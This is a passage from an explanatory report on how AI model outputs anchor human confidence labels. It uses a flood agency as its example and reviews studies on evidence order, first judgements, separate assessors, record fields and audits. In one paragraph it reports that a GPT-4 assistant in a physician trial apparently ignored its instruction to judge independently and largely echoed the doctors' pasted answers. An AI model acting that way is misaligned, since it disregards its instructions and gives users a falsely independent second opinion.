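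Asking an analyst to choose a label before she sees the output would not stop her from rerunning the model until the output supports that label. It might make rerunning more tempting, because she would already have a label to defend. To detect this, an auditor would need the discarded runs, and would look for a first output just below a cut-off, followed by repeated runs that end just above it.

### Mechanisms and remedies

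More than one mechanism can affect the same record. A forecaster may leave a prefilled "high" in place both because they are in a hurry and because they would have to justify changing it. The remedies below are based on how each mechanism would work.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | Main support | Remedy it would call for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Labels stop at the acceptable value nearest the number | Theory of numerical anchoring, with evidence against its steps | Choose the label before seeing the number |
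| Selective recall | Notes contain more evidence that fits the number | Early experiments, with later failures to replicate | Go through a fixed list of evidence, including evidence against |
| Easier question | The label follows the forecaster's own probability even when the model's is hidden | Argument | Ask about gauges and past storms separately |
| Imitation | Labels drift over many cases and stay shifted without the model | Experiments on pairs of people | Compare labels with agreed reference cases |
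| Number as advice | Influence depends on the model's record and known faults | Experiments on numerical estimates | Show the model's test record and its missing inputs |
| Conversion rule | "High" becomes much more common at a cut-off | Documented rules; argument for their effect | Remove the rule |
| Displayed or prefilled form | Labels change when only the form changes | Argument | Leave the field blank and move the number elsewhere |
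| Time pressure | Labels match the number more closely near deadlines | Argument for labels; one experiment on estimates | Rate the evidence earlier |
| One-sided justification | Filed labels differ from private ones | Argument | Ask for reasons for agreement too |
| Copied labels | Labels stay the same after the evidence changes | Argument for people; a related test of one language model | Clear the label at each update |
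| Label chosen first | Runs repeat until the output passes a cut-off | Bank records of loan ratings | Keep every run and its inputs |

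## Which changes to the review process keep the label independent?

Several remedies involve changing who sees the model's number, and when. The flood agency could show the forecaster the 0.82 only after she has read the evidence, or only after she has filed her own judgement, or it could withhold the number from whoever chooses the label. Researchers have tried versions of all three, but they measured estimates and diagnoses, not verbal confidence labels.

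### Evidence before the number

The easiest change is to move the model's output to the end of the file, after the gauge readings, the radar picture and the past storms. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) tested this order on people in *Bias by Necessity*, a preprint mainly about language models. They recruited 312 participants online and analysed the answers of 289, who estimated eight quantities such as the length of the Mississippi. Some saw an anchor that was clearly too high or too low and then read background information, while the others read the background first.

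The preprint measures anchoring as

|estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|.

A score of 0 means the estimate equals the anchor, and a score of 1 means it is as far from the anchor as the true value is. Lower scores mean stronger anchoring, the reverse of Jacowitz and Kahneman's index. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last.

Nobody in this experiment wrote down a first judgement, so it supports reading the evidence first but no stricter rule. It also had no group without an anchor, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.68 and 1 came from anchoring and how much from ordinary error. Some caution about the figures is also sensible, because Wu and colleagues report a standardised difference of 0.52 but their test statistic implies about 0.76, and they provide the preregistrations only on request.

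In the second experiment, 175 people each made estimates while remembering a two-digit number and while remembering a six-digit number. The order mattered more when they had six digits to remember. A forecaster watching several rivers at once may therefore gain more from changing the order than one with less to do.

*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar pattern in shoppers' ratings, which more closely followed what participants had read when an AI summary came before the user reviews than when it came after. This was mostly because the summary had more influence when it came first. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

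Putting the number last should reduce insufficient adjustment and selective recall, because the forecaster already knows about the two failed gauges when she reaches the 0.82. But she then reads the number just before she chooses a label, so she can still answer the easier question of how probable the flood is. She can also scroll to the end and read the number first.

### A first judgement on each case

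Under a stricter rule, the forecaster files her own probability and confidence label before the software shows her the model's output. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of this order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI system scored each finding from 0 to 1 and marked it with a red triangle if the score reached 0.6. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles from the start, while the other eight gave provisional answers before seeing them and could then revise those answers.

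| Result | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings reported, AI score 0.55–0.59 | 20% | 25% |
| Findings reported, AI score 0.60–0.65 | 48% | 40% |
| Correct answers, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The AI flagged only 11 percent of findings, so both groups matched it most of the time by reporting nothing. The triangle, which appears at a score of 0.6, had a more visible effect. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, the share of findings reported rose by 28 percentage points across that threshold, where the score hardly changed. Among those who made a first judgement without it, the share rose by 15 points. The triangle resembles an office rule that turns a number into a word, and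 making a first judgement seems to have reduced its effect.

This happened mostly with findings that were not urgent. When the AI flagged a life-threatening problem, the two groups reported it about equally often (67 and 65 percent), perhaps because radiologists examined such cases more closely whatever the screen showed. If flood forecasters behave similarly, the rule will make the most difference in routine cases.

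Making a first judgement did not slow the radiologists down, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the group that answered first made very little use of the AI. Its members changed 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept about 95 percent of those that conflicted with the AI's. Many of the answers they kept were wrong. The group's final answers were right 90 percent of the time and the AI's 94 percent, and the two disagreed on 11 percent of findings. A finding is either present or absent, so one of them was right in each disagreement. To be 4 points more accurate overall, the AI must have been right in about 7.5 of those 11 points, or roughly two thirds of the disagreements.

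When these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion. Writing an answer down may have made them surer of it. A forecaster who has filed "high confidence" might similarly see less reason to send someone to read the water level by hand. The evidence is thin, because radiologists in both groups asked for a second opinion on only about 1 percent of findings.

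Physicians revised more readily in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025). Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85 percent on average, and those who first wrote their own answers scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, doctors who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher. Among those who answered first, seeing the AI's opinion raised the score for these parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Answering first added about a minute to a case of ten and a half minutes, or a minute and a half excluding doctors who didn't follow the procedure.

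The comparison is flawed because doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but it apparently did not. Its answers overlapped fully with the doctors' first answers in 48 percent of cases when it had received them, and in 3 percent when it had not. These doctors therefore got a second opinion that partly repeated their own, which may be why they did no better. A flood agency that uses a language model for a second opinion should keep the forecaster's first judgement out of the prompt.

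Radiologists who look for lung nodules on CT scans have argued for years about whether to see the AI's output from the start or only after their own reading. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a systematic review, found two studies that compared these orders. Radiologists detected about 2 percentage points more of the nodules when they saw the output after their own reading, but took longer. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, also describes showing the output from the start as faster and only slightly less accurate. The size of the delay is uncertain. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled the available studies and estimated that consulting the AI second adds 78 seconds to an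 unaided reading, with a 95 percent interval from 58 seconds saved to 213 added.

For the flood agency, an extra minute on each of 200 files adds a little over three hours of work. The agency can easily spare that time in an ordinary week, but less easily on the night of a storm.

Making a judgement first doesn't stop people from moving toward the model's figure afterwards. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues had estimated every image unaided two weeks earlier, and still gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own. The same paper cites general practitioners who moved 54 percent of the way toward an AI's estimate of cancer risk, whereas people move about 30 percent of the way toward advice in general. Such movement may be sensible for a probability but seldom is for a label, so the agency should lock the first label and let the forecaster change it only by naming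 a piece of evidence, other than the model's number, that she had missed.

The rule also doesn't help if the forecaster bases the label on her own probability. Asking for the label before the probability might reduce this, but she will probably already have a figure in mind.

### Influence from earlier cases

Making a judgement before seeing the model's output can't prevent influence from earlier cases, and that influence may explain the drift that Li and colleagues found. If a winter of outputs near 0 or 1 has made "medium" seem too timid to a forecaster, she applies that standard to today's case before she opens the output.

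To check whether forecasters' standards have changed, the agency could have them label 20 old files, without the model's outputs, in October, January and April. Hiding the output in a random half of this week's files would not reveal a change, because the new standard would affect both halves. If a forecaster gives "high confidence" to 6 of the old files in October and 11 in April, her standard has changed, since the evidence in the files is the same. She may remember some of the files, so it would be better to use three comparable sets and give different forecasters different sets in each round. At ten minutes a file, each round would take her more than three hours. Discussing her labels alongside agreed examples of "low", "medium" and "high" might then restore her earlier standard, though nobody has tested this on confidence labels.

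### A website that hid the crowd's forecast

Forecasters can also anchor on one another. Estimize is a website where financial professionals, students and other volunteers predict companies' earnings per share. Until late 2015, its users could see everyone else's forecasts before making their own. For *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019), Da and Huang worked with the site to hide those forecasts from randomly chosen users, who still saw past earnings and the average Wall Street forecast. The researchers matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see the crowd's forecasts.

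Individually, the blind forecasts were slightly worse, by about a fifth of a cent per share. Their average was nevertheless more accurate than the average of the matched forecasts for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would give a result at least this favourable about 2 percent of the time. (Da and Huang report a much smaller probability, which a simple count of wins does not support.)

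Worse forecasts can have a better average because of an identity that holds for any group:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

Suppose a river will peak at 52 decimetres and two forecasters make estimates, first separately and then after seeing a colleague's figure of 56.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average squared error | Squared error of their average |
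|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 48 | 58 | 26 | 1 |
| After seeing 56 | 53 | 57 | 13 | 9 |

Both forecasters become more accurate when they see the colleague's figure, but their average becomes less accurate because their errors no longer cancel out. Da and Huang found the same thing in a pilot with 13 companies. Blind users could revise their forecasts right after submitting them. The average of the first versions was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies and less accurate for two. The same people made both sets, so differences in skill can't explain the result.

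Estimize began hiding the crowd's forecasts from everyone in November 2015. Its average forecast beat Wall Street's 56.7 percent of the time before the experiments and 64.1 percent of the time in the year after the switch. Other changes in those years may have contributed to the gain, although the comparison with Wall Street accounts for earnings becoming easier to predict in general. The gain was smaller, and not clearly distinguishable from chance, for earnings that more than 30 people had forecast.

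If five flood forecasters review the same file, the agency should average their first judgements, even if each forecaster would like to revise after seeing the others. Without that revision, each forecaster's own record will look a little worse. Five "high confidence" labels are also much better evidence of agreement if nobody has seen another person's label or the model's output. The Estimize experiments measured earnings forecasts, so they support hiding labels only indirectly.

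### One person for the evidence, another for the estimate

The most thorough way to separate the confidence label from the probability is to assign them to two people. An assessor receives the gauge readings, the radar picture, a list of comparable storms and the results of the model's past tests. She also learns whether today's inputs lie within the range that the developers tested. She does not see the model's output or anyone's estimate of the flood's probability. She chooses the label and gives her reasons. A combiner produces the final probability from the model's output and the forecasters' first judgements.

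An assessor can state her confidence in a probability without seeing it, because the label should reflect the quality of the evidence, and most of what determines that quality is in her file. She can see that two gauges have failed and that no similar storm is on record, and those facts are the same whether the model gives 0.3 or 0.82.

This arrangement removes the displayed number, so the assessor can't start from it or leave a label that matches it. It also removes what discourages her from disagreeing with the model, since she doesn't know the model's output. The combiner should settle on one run of the model before opening the label. Otherwise he could see that the label is "high" and rerun the model until its output looks strong enough to match. The assessor may still work out a rough probability from the gauges and grade that instead, so the agency shouldn't ask her for one.

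Breast screening is a partial precedent for dividing the review between an assessor and a combiner. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes the usual routine, in which two radiologists read a mammogram independently and arbitration settles any disagreement. Programmes differ in how much the readers know of each other's work. Unlike the assessor and the combiner, both readers answer the same question. No trial has compared this division with a single reviewer on confidence labels, so the case for it rests on the ways it stops a model's number from influencing the label.

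The split takes staff time. If an assessor needs ten minutes per file, 200 files take her about 33 hours. A small agency could reserve the split for forecasts that might trigger an evacuation and for a random sample of the rest. Forecasters would also label the sampled files in the ordinary way, so the agency could see how often their labels differ from the assessor's.

### Prompts, warnings and feedback

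An easier change is to show everyone the number and ask them to think harder about it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested features meant to keep people from quickly accepting an AI's advice, such as asking for their own answer first. These features reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people tended to find the most effective features frustrating or cumbersome.

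A later study with 373 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), found that three such features failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. They failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A forecaster can check a one-line list of failed gauges in seconds, but a three-paragraph explanation from the model would probably take longer to check than the gauges themselves.

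Choosing "low confidence" means admitting that one doesn't know much, and AI advice appears to make people less willing to do that. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. When money depended on their answers, participants with advice declined 7 percent of the time. The money also made people request advice less often and, the paper's later experiments suggest, override it more. An agency that copied this incentive would have to reward well-founded labels, since a bonus for writing "low" would only produce more "low" labels.

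Plain warnings to people have little direct evidence behind them. Everett and colleagues reminded doctors that the AI could be wrong, but they reminded both groups, so their trial can't show what the reminder did. (A warning to disregard earlier scores helped one LLM judge on one task and not on another.)

People's beliefs about what will happen to the AI's result may matter more. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, wrong AI results influenced radiologists less when they were told the results would be deleted than when they were told the results would stay in the patient's file. Perhaps radiologists find it harder to contradict an AI result when a lawyer or supervisor might later see that they did. If so, the pressure is the same as under a rule that requires people to justify only disagreement. Deleting the flood model's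 outputs would make the labels impossible to audit, though. The agency could instead keep the outputs in a log that auditors can read but a forecaster's supervisor cannot, although it is unclear whether this would reassure forecasters.

In the same pilot, radiologists performed better when the AI drew a box around the suspicious area, even when the AI was wrong. A box directs attention to evidence that a radiologist can inspect. The nearest equivalent for a flood forecast would be to mark the gauges that most affected the model's output and leave out the probability.

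Feedback on correctness reduced the drift in Li and colleagues' experiment but did not correct the false belief of the physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues. It also cannot test a single confidence label, because neither a flood nor a dry week shows whether the label was right. A better check is how far the probability moves when missing evidence arrives. If somebody reads the upstream level by hand after each forecast, probabilities labelled "high" should usually change by a few points and those labelled "low" by much more. If both change equally, the forecasters learn that their labels carry no information. This check requires extra readings on days when everyone already feels sure, which an overconfident office is least likely to order.

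### Using the model fully in the probability

One obvious objection to hiding a good model's output is that it contains information the forecaster lacks, so the agency wastes what it paid for. The veterinary radiologists' results justify this worry. They answered before seeing the AI's output, hardly revised their answers afterward, and ended up less accurate than the AI.

A forecaster who sticks to her first estimate can lose a lot of accuracy. In the earlier river-level example, her error variance is 16, compared with 3.2 if she gives the model its best weight. But she doesn't have to revise her estimate, because the combiner can calculate the weighted average for her. The final estimate then makes full use of the model, and the label remains the one the assessor chose without seeing the model's estimate.

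Keeping the first estimate independent also makes the model more useful, because a forecaster who has copied the model can't correct its errors. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only where the human readers do not share them.

The assessor's findings should reach the combiner, because they affect how much weight to give the model. Suppose the two failed gauges raise the model's error variance from 4 to 16. The best weight on the model then falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If the forecaster's first estimate is 60 decimetres and the model gives 50, the combined estimate rises from 52 to 55. With no similar storm on record, the 16 would be a rough guess, but keeping the weight at 0.8 would mean assuming that the failures made no difference.

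Some information is lost when the assessor can't see the model's output. If the model gives a 0.05 chance of a flood while the river is already near the top of its banks, the conflict is a sign that something has broken. It also matters to the label, because consistency is part of the evidence basis. The combiner should then return the file to the assessor and say that the output conflicts with the gauges, without giving the figure. She may be able to guess the figure from that, so the agency should keep her original label beside the new one. If returned files nearly always come back with a label closer to the model's number, the returns are letting the number influence the label.

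## What should the record itself contain?

An auditor who arrives a year later will have only the written record, even if the flood agency hid the model's number, locked first judgements and had a separate assessor assign the label. If the entry is only "0.82, likely, high confidence", she can't tell whether anyone looked at the gauges. Other people may rely on the record much sooner. Dhami (2018) points out that intelligence analysts have to build on earlier reports, so a misunderstood statement of uncertainty in one can lead to compound errors in later ones.

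Six fields would help a later reader to judge whether the forecaster earned the label.

| Field | What a later reader can check | Support for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Model output, with the model's version and the conditions in which its developers tested it | Whether the number deserved trust that day | Argument |
| First judgement, with the time | How far the forecaster moved after seeing the output | Experiments on estimates and diagnoses; argument for recording the time |
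| Final probability | Calibration over many cases | Experiments on how readers understand likelihood terms |
| Confidence label | Whether "high" judgements held up better than "low" ones | Argument, with evidence that readers misinterpret labels |
| Evidence basis, in a sentence that does not cite the number | Whether the evidence fits the label | Experiments with readers |
| What would change the label | Whether it was worth waiting or taking another measurement | An experiment with readers |

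None of these experiments tested whether a field on the form stops forecasters from copying a model's number into the label, so only reasoning supports the form as a whole.

The sentence on the evidence basis may mention how the model performed in past tests, but not its current output. "The model shows a strong signal" breaks this rule even though it contains no number. A colleague who reads only the sentence on the evidence basis should be able to guess the confidence label.

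### Two records of one forecast

In case B of the flood example, the model gives 0.82 even though two gauges have failed and no similar storm is on record. Suppose the forecaster opens the model's output at 14:30. She might file either of the two records below, whose details are invented.

| Field | Anchored record | Sound record |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 0.82 | 0.82, version 4.1. Two of six gauges missing, readings filled in from neighbours. Tested only with all six working. |
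| First judgement | 0.82, high confidence, filed at 14:32 | 0.70, low confidence, filed at 14:20 |
| Final probability | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Confidence label | High | Low |
| Evidence basis | The model gives a strong signal of flooding. | Two upstream gauges have failed, and no similar storm is on record. |
| What would change the label | New information. | A hand reading of the upstream level would raise it to medium. Without records of similar storms, it should not reach high. |

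Someone who reads the anchored record can't tell that the software estimated two of the gauge readings. If the developers later discover that version 4.1 overestimates floods on saturated ground, the agency can use the recorded version number to find every forecast that relied on that version.

The times show that the anchored record has no real first judgement, because the forecaster filed it two minutes after opening the model's output. Without the times, an auditor would see two matching figures and couldn't rule out that the forecaster had reached 0.82 on her own. In the sound record, the forecaster moved from 0.70 to 0.76, halfway to the model's figure. She gave the two estimates equal weight because the failed gauges had made the model less reliable. She could still write "low" because the label describes how well supported the result is, and the weights only combine the two estimates.

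"The model gives a strong signal of flooding" would have been just as true if every gauge had worked, so it can't explain why the label should be "high" in case B. The sentence in the sound record fits only case B. Similarly, "new information" could change any forecast, but the sound record names the measurement the emergency manager should order.

If the river floods, the anchored record will look slightly better. Its squared error will be (1 − 0.82)², or 0.03, while the sound record's will be (1 − 0.76)², or 0.06. A supervisor who judges forecasters by single outcomes would therefore reward the wrong record.

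### Numbers for the probability

Two experiments support writing the final probability as a number. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from published US intelligence reports, each containing a likelihood term. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer meant. One group saw only the words, a second could click to open the official table of ranges, a third could hold the mouse over the term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence.

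*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent, with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants read an invented forecast about the survival of displaced civilians, with the probability given as a term, a range or both. The table gives results for participants who had first seen the scale with its ranges.

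| Format | Wintle and colleagues: average overlap | Wintle and colleagues: best estimate in range | Mandel and Irwin: average overlap | Mandel and Irwin: best estimate in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% | 40% | 40% |
| Words, with a link to the table | 39% | 64% | – | – |
| Words, with a pop-up range | 40% | 65% | – | – |
| Words and range together | 66% | 82% | 72% | 69% |
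| Range only | – | – | 75% | 69% |

Wintle and colleagues calculated overlap by dividing the part of a reader's range that fell inside the official range by the whole span that the two ranges covered. The result is not the share of readers who understood the term correctly. "Very likely" officially means 80 to 95 percent, so a reader who answers 82 to 88 percent gets 6/15, or 40 percent, although her whole answer lies inside the official range. Mandel and Irwin divided by the reader's own range, which gives her 100 percent, so the overlap figures from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

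Both experiments made the task easy for people who saw a range, since it was still on the screen when they answered. Surprisingly, three in ten of Mandel and Irwin's participants still gave a best estimate outside the range they saw. Among those who saw only words, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50 percent. The forecast's wording may have contributed, because it said that *half* the civilians were likely or unlikely to survive (or die), and some people may have repeated that figure.

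Adding words to the range gave no advantage over the range alone. The flood record can therefore give 0.76 without a likelihood term. If the agency's rules require a term, the term's range should appear beside it. Only 47 percent of the participants who had a link to the official table opened it, so a scale in an appendix won't help most readers.

### Why the confidence label should not get a number

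For its fourth assessment, the climate panel defined confidence labels by numbers, as it did likelihood terms. The IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* defined "very high confidence" as at least a 9 out of 10 chance of being correct, "high" as about 8 out of 10 and "medium" as about 5 out of 10. The website Understanding Uncertainty reproduces the full scale, on which "low" meant about 2 out of 10. It also reproduces the panel's likelihood scale, on which "very likely" meant a probability above 90 percent. The two scales had almost merged, since a finding with a 95 percent chance of being correct was both "very likely" and one of "very high confidence".

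If labels are defined this way, a forecaster who puts the chance of a flood at 0.82 has to write "high confidence", whether or not the gauges work. "Low confidence that the river will flood" would mean that it probably won't. She would therefore have to file the anchored label in case B.

Recording confidence as a percentage can confuse readers, even when it refers to a different claim from the forecast. For example, a record might give an 82 percent chance of a flood and an 80 percent chance that the right probability lies between 0.75 and 0.88. These are separate claims, but a hurried reader could easily mistake one percentage for the other.

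After dropping these odds, the IPCC warned in its 2013 report on physical science that the report's uncertainties would be difficult to compare directly with those in the fourth assessment, partly because the guidance had changed. An agency that redefines its labels will have the same trouble comparing old records with new ones.

The record could also keep the confidence label as a word and widen the probability range when confidence is lower. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, tested this in two experiments, with 275 and 796 participants, who read analysts' judgements about military operations. Ranges helped participants understand the likelihood terms but not the confidence levels. Neither the width of participants' own ranges nor their decisions about the operations properly reflected the analyst's confidence.

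In a third experiment, with 510 people, Duke told some participants where the analyst's uncertainty came from, and their approval of the operation followed the confidence level more closely. This supports recording the evidence behind a confidence label, although the participants were reading labels, not choosing them.

### What would change the label

ODNI's *ICD 203*, the American directive on analytic standards, already includes something close to the last two fields. Under it, analysts should note the causes of uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge or out-of-date information, and, where appropriate, name indicators that would make a judgement more or less uncertain.

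Readers consider whether further investigation could change an assessment when they decide whether to wait. In the first survey experiment by Friedman and Zeckhauser, 223 national security professionals read about decisions such as whether to raid a compound where rebels might be holding hostages. The researchers randomly varied the probability that the hostages were there, the amount of reliable evidence, the disagreement among analysts, and whether further investigation could substantially change the assessment. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that decision makers should gather more information first. When analysts largely agreed, the average rating was 5.19 if further investigation could change the assessment and 4.31 if it probably could not.

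Friedman and Zeckhauser's account of the search for Osama bin Laden shows why the prospect of learning more deserves its own field. After the first reports about the compound in Abbottabad in autumn 2010, President Obama asked for other ways to learn who lived there. By the following spring, officials had run out of practical ways to find out more, and the occupants might leave at any time. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the prospect of learning more was the only major part of the uncertainty that had changed, and that this change was decisive. A flood record should likewise state when no useful measurement is possible before Friday, because the manager then has no reason to postpone a decision.

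A single label such as "medium confidence" can't convey all this. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's second experiment, 1,000 people rated their own political forecasts on the three parts of confidence: reliable evidence, room for reasonable disagreement and responsiveness to new information. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time. For the 2016 US presidential election, they tended to report plenty of evidence and little prospect of changing their minds, but also unusually wide room for disagreement.

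### A routine check

Even a carefully completed form can contain a copied label, so the agency should regularly test a sample of records, perhaps 60 every three months. For each case, a second reviewer works from the same kind of file as the assessor, without the model's output, any probability, the filed label or the reasons for that label. She chooses a label, and an auditor compares it with the one on file.

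A rater should assess the reasoning in a record, not just check that the form is complete. *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes how scoring reports against the US analytic standards can turn into box-ticking. Raters are supposed to decide whether an analyst has properly separated information from assumptions, but because this is hard, a tired rater may check only that the report contains some such separation. A rater of flood records could likewise give full marks to "the model gives a strong signal of flooding" just because the box contains a reason.

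Two careful people will sometimes choose different labels, so the auditor should look at the direction of the disagreements. Suppose the second reviewer disagrees with 12 of 30 labels beside outputs above 0.8 and 12 of 30 beside lower outputs. If these are ordinary differences of opinion, the filed label should be the higher one in about half the disagreements in each group. If it is higher in 11 of 12 beside the large outputs but only 6 of 12 beside the others, the model's number has probably raised the labels. Chance would produce 11 or more out of 12 only about 0.3 percent of the time, and a second reviewer who was just stricter would have chosen lower labels in both groups.

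The auditor must pick records at random or by the model's output, not by the filed label. A second reviewer can only match or lower a "high", so any disagreement in a sample of "high" records would make the labels look inflated. The auditor should also ask the forecaster about large differences between the two labels, since she may have had information that isn't in the file, such as a phone call from a farmer upstream.

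Later, the agency can test whether "high confidence" judgements needed less revision or proved more accurate than "low" ones. Labels copied from the model's probability can easily pass the accuracy test. For a calibrated probability p, the average squared error is p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 0.24 when p is 0.6. If forecasters wrote "high" beside every 0.95 and "low" beside every 0.6, the "high" forecasts would be much more accurate even if nobody had looked at a gauge. The agency should therefore compare labels only among forecasts with similar probabilities.

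Even then, accuracy may not differ, because floods follow 82 percent of calibrated forecasts of 0.82 whether or not the gauges work. But with two gauges down, the hand reading described earlier has a 70 percent chance of raising the probability to 0.97 and a 30 percent chance of lowering it to 0.47, an average change of 21 percentage points (0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35). With working gauges, a reading might change it by only 3 points. How much a forecast changes after a new reading is therefore a better test of its label than accuracy, provided that someone takes the same readings after both kinds of forecast.

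The accuracy test also needs many more records. If floods followed 82 percent of forecasts labeled "high" confidence but only 70 percent of those labeled "low", all with the same stated probability, the agency would need nearly 200 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A small agency might need years to collect that many.

### Longer forms, stock reasons and false precision

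Software can fill in the model's version, the conditions it was tested under and the times, so the forecaster only has to write two sentences. At two minutes a file, 200 files take less than seven hours. The routine check takes the second reviewer ten hours, at ten minutes for each of 60 files.

The sentences may become formulaic, and by February forecasters could be pasting "gauge data incomplete" into every record. A search for identical sentences would find the copied ones, and asking for the names of the failed gauges would make pasting harder. But a forecaster can still choose "high" because of the model's number and then write a plausible reason for it. No field in the record prevents this, and it will be visible in the second reviewer's labels only as a pattern over many records.

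A figure such as 0.76 can also suggest a measurement that nobody made. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, where an analyst named Barnes promoted the use of figures such as "1/10" beside likelihood terms. His colleagues resisted at first, partly because readers might think that someone had calculated the numbers scientifically. Barnes reported that his colleagues got used to the figures, which drew more attention to the judgements themselves. Because he had promoted the change, his account is weak evidence that the fear was unfounded. There is little evidence for the fear either, since researchers have rarely tested rigorously whether precise probabilities bias analysts or decision makers, according to *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017). The agency could publish "about 75 percent"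 and keep 0.76 in the record, where auditors need it to measure how much weight the model was given.

### Dropping the label

If confidence labels follow numbers so easily, the agency could stop using the labels. National Intelligence University asks whether American agencies should have confidence levels at all, and lists four options: doing nothing, improving the guidance, making the concept more rigorous, or replacing confidence levels. One of its main complaints is that the same factors matter for both probability and confidence, which leaves analysts and readers unsure what a confidence level conveys.

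A probability range could replace the label. The forecaster might give 0.75 to 0.88 when all the gauges work and 0.55 to 0.93 when two have failed. The ranges show the difference between the two cases, and readers seem to understand numbers better than words. There would also be no label for the model's output to influence.

However, many models also produce ranges, which a forecaster can copy as easily as a single number. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn against treating such output as an objective measure of ambiguity, because most statistical models rely on debatable assumptions. If the flood software treats its estimates for the missing gauges as real readings, its range may be as narrow in case B as in case A. A forecaster with very strong prior beliefs might also give a narrow range despite having hardly any evidence.

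The range also needs a confidence level. A forecaster who wants higher confidence has to give a wider range, and "between 0.55 and 0.93" doesn't show which level she used. The record should also include the reason the range is wide, because the manager needs to know whether the cause is a gauge that somebody could read by hand or a disagreement that can't be settled by Friday.

A record with a range, a sentence on the evidence and a note of what would change the judgement would resolve most of these objections, and little would be lost by omitting the label. The label's remaining advantage is that an agency can sort and count hundreds of records by it, which is much harder with free text. That is reason enough to keep it while the routine checks are running. If the checks show that probabilities marked "high" change as much as those marked "low", the agency should drop the label and keep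 the other fields.
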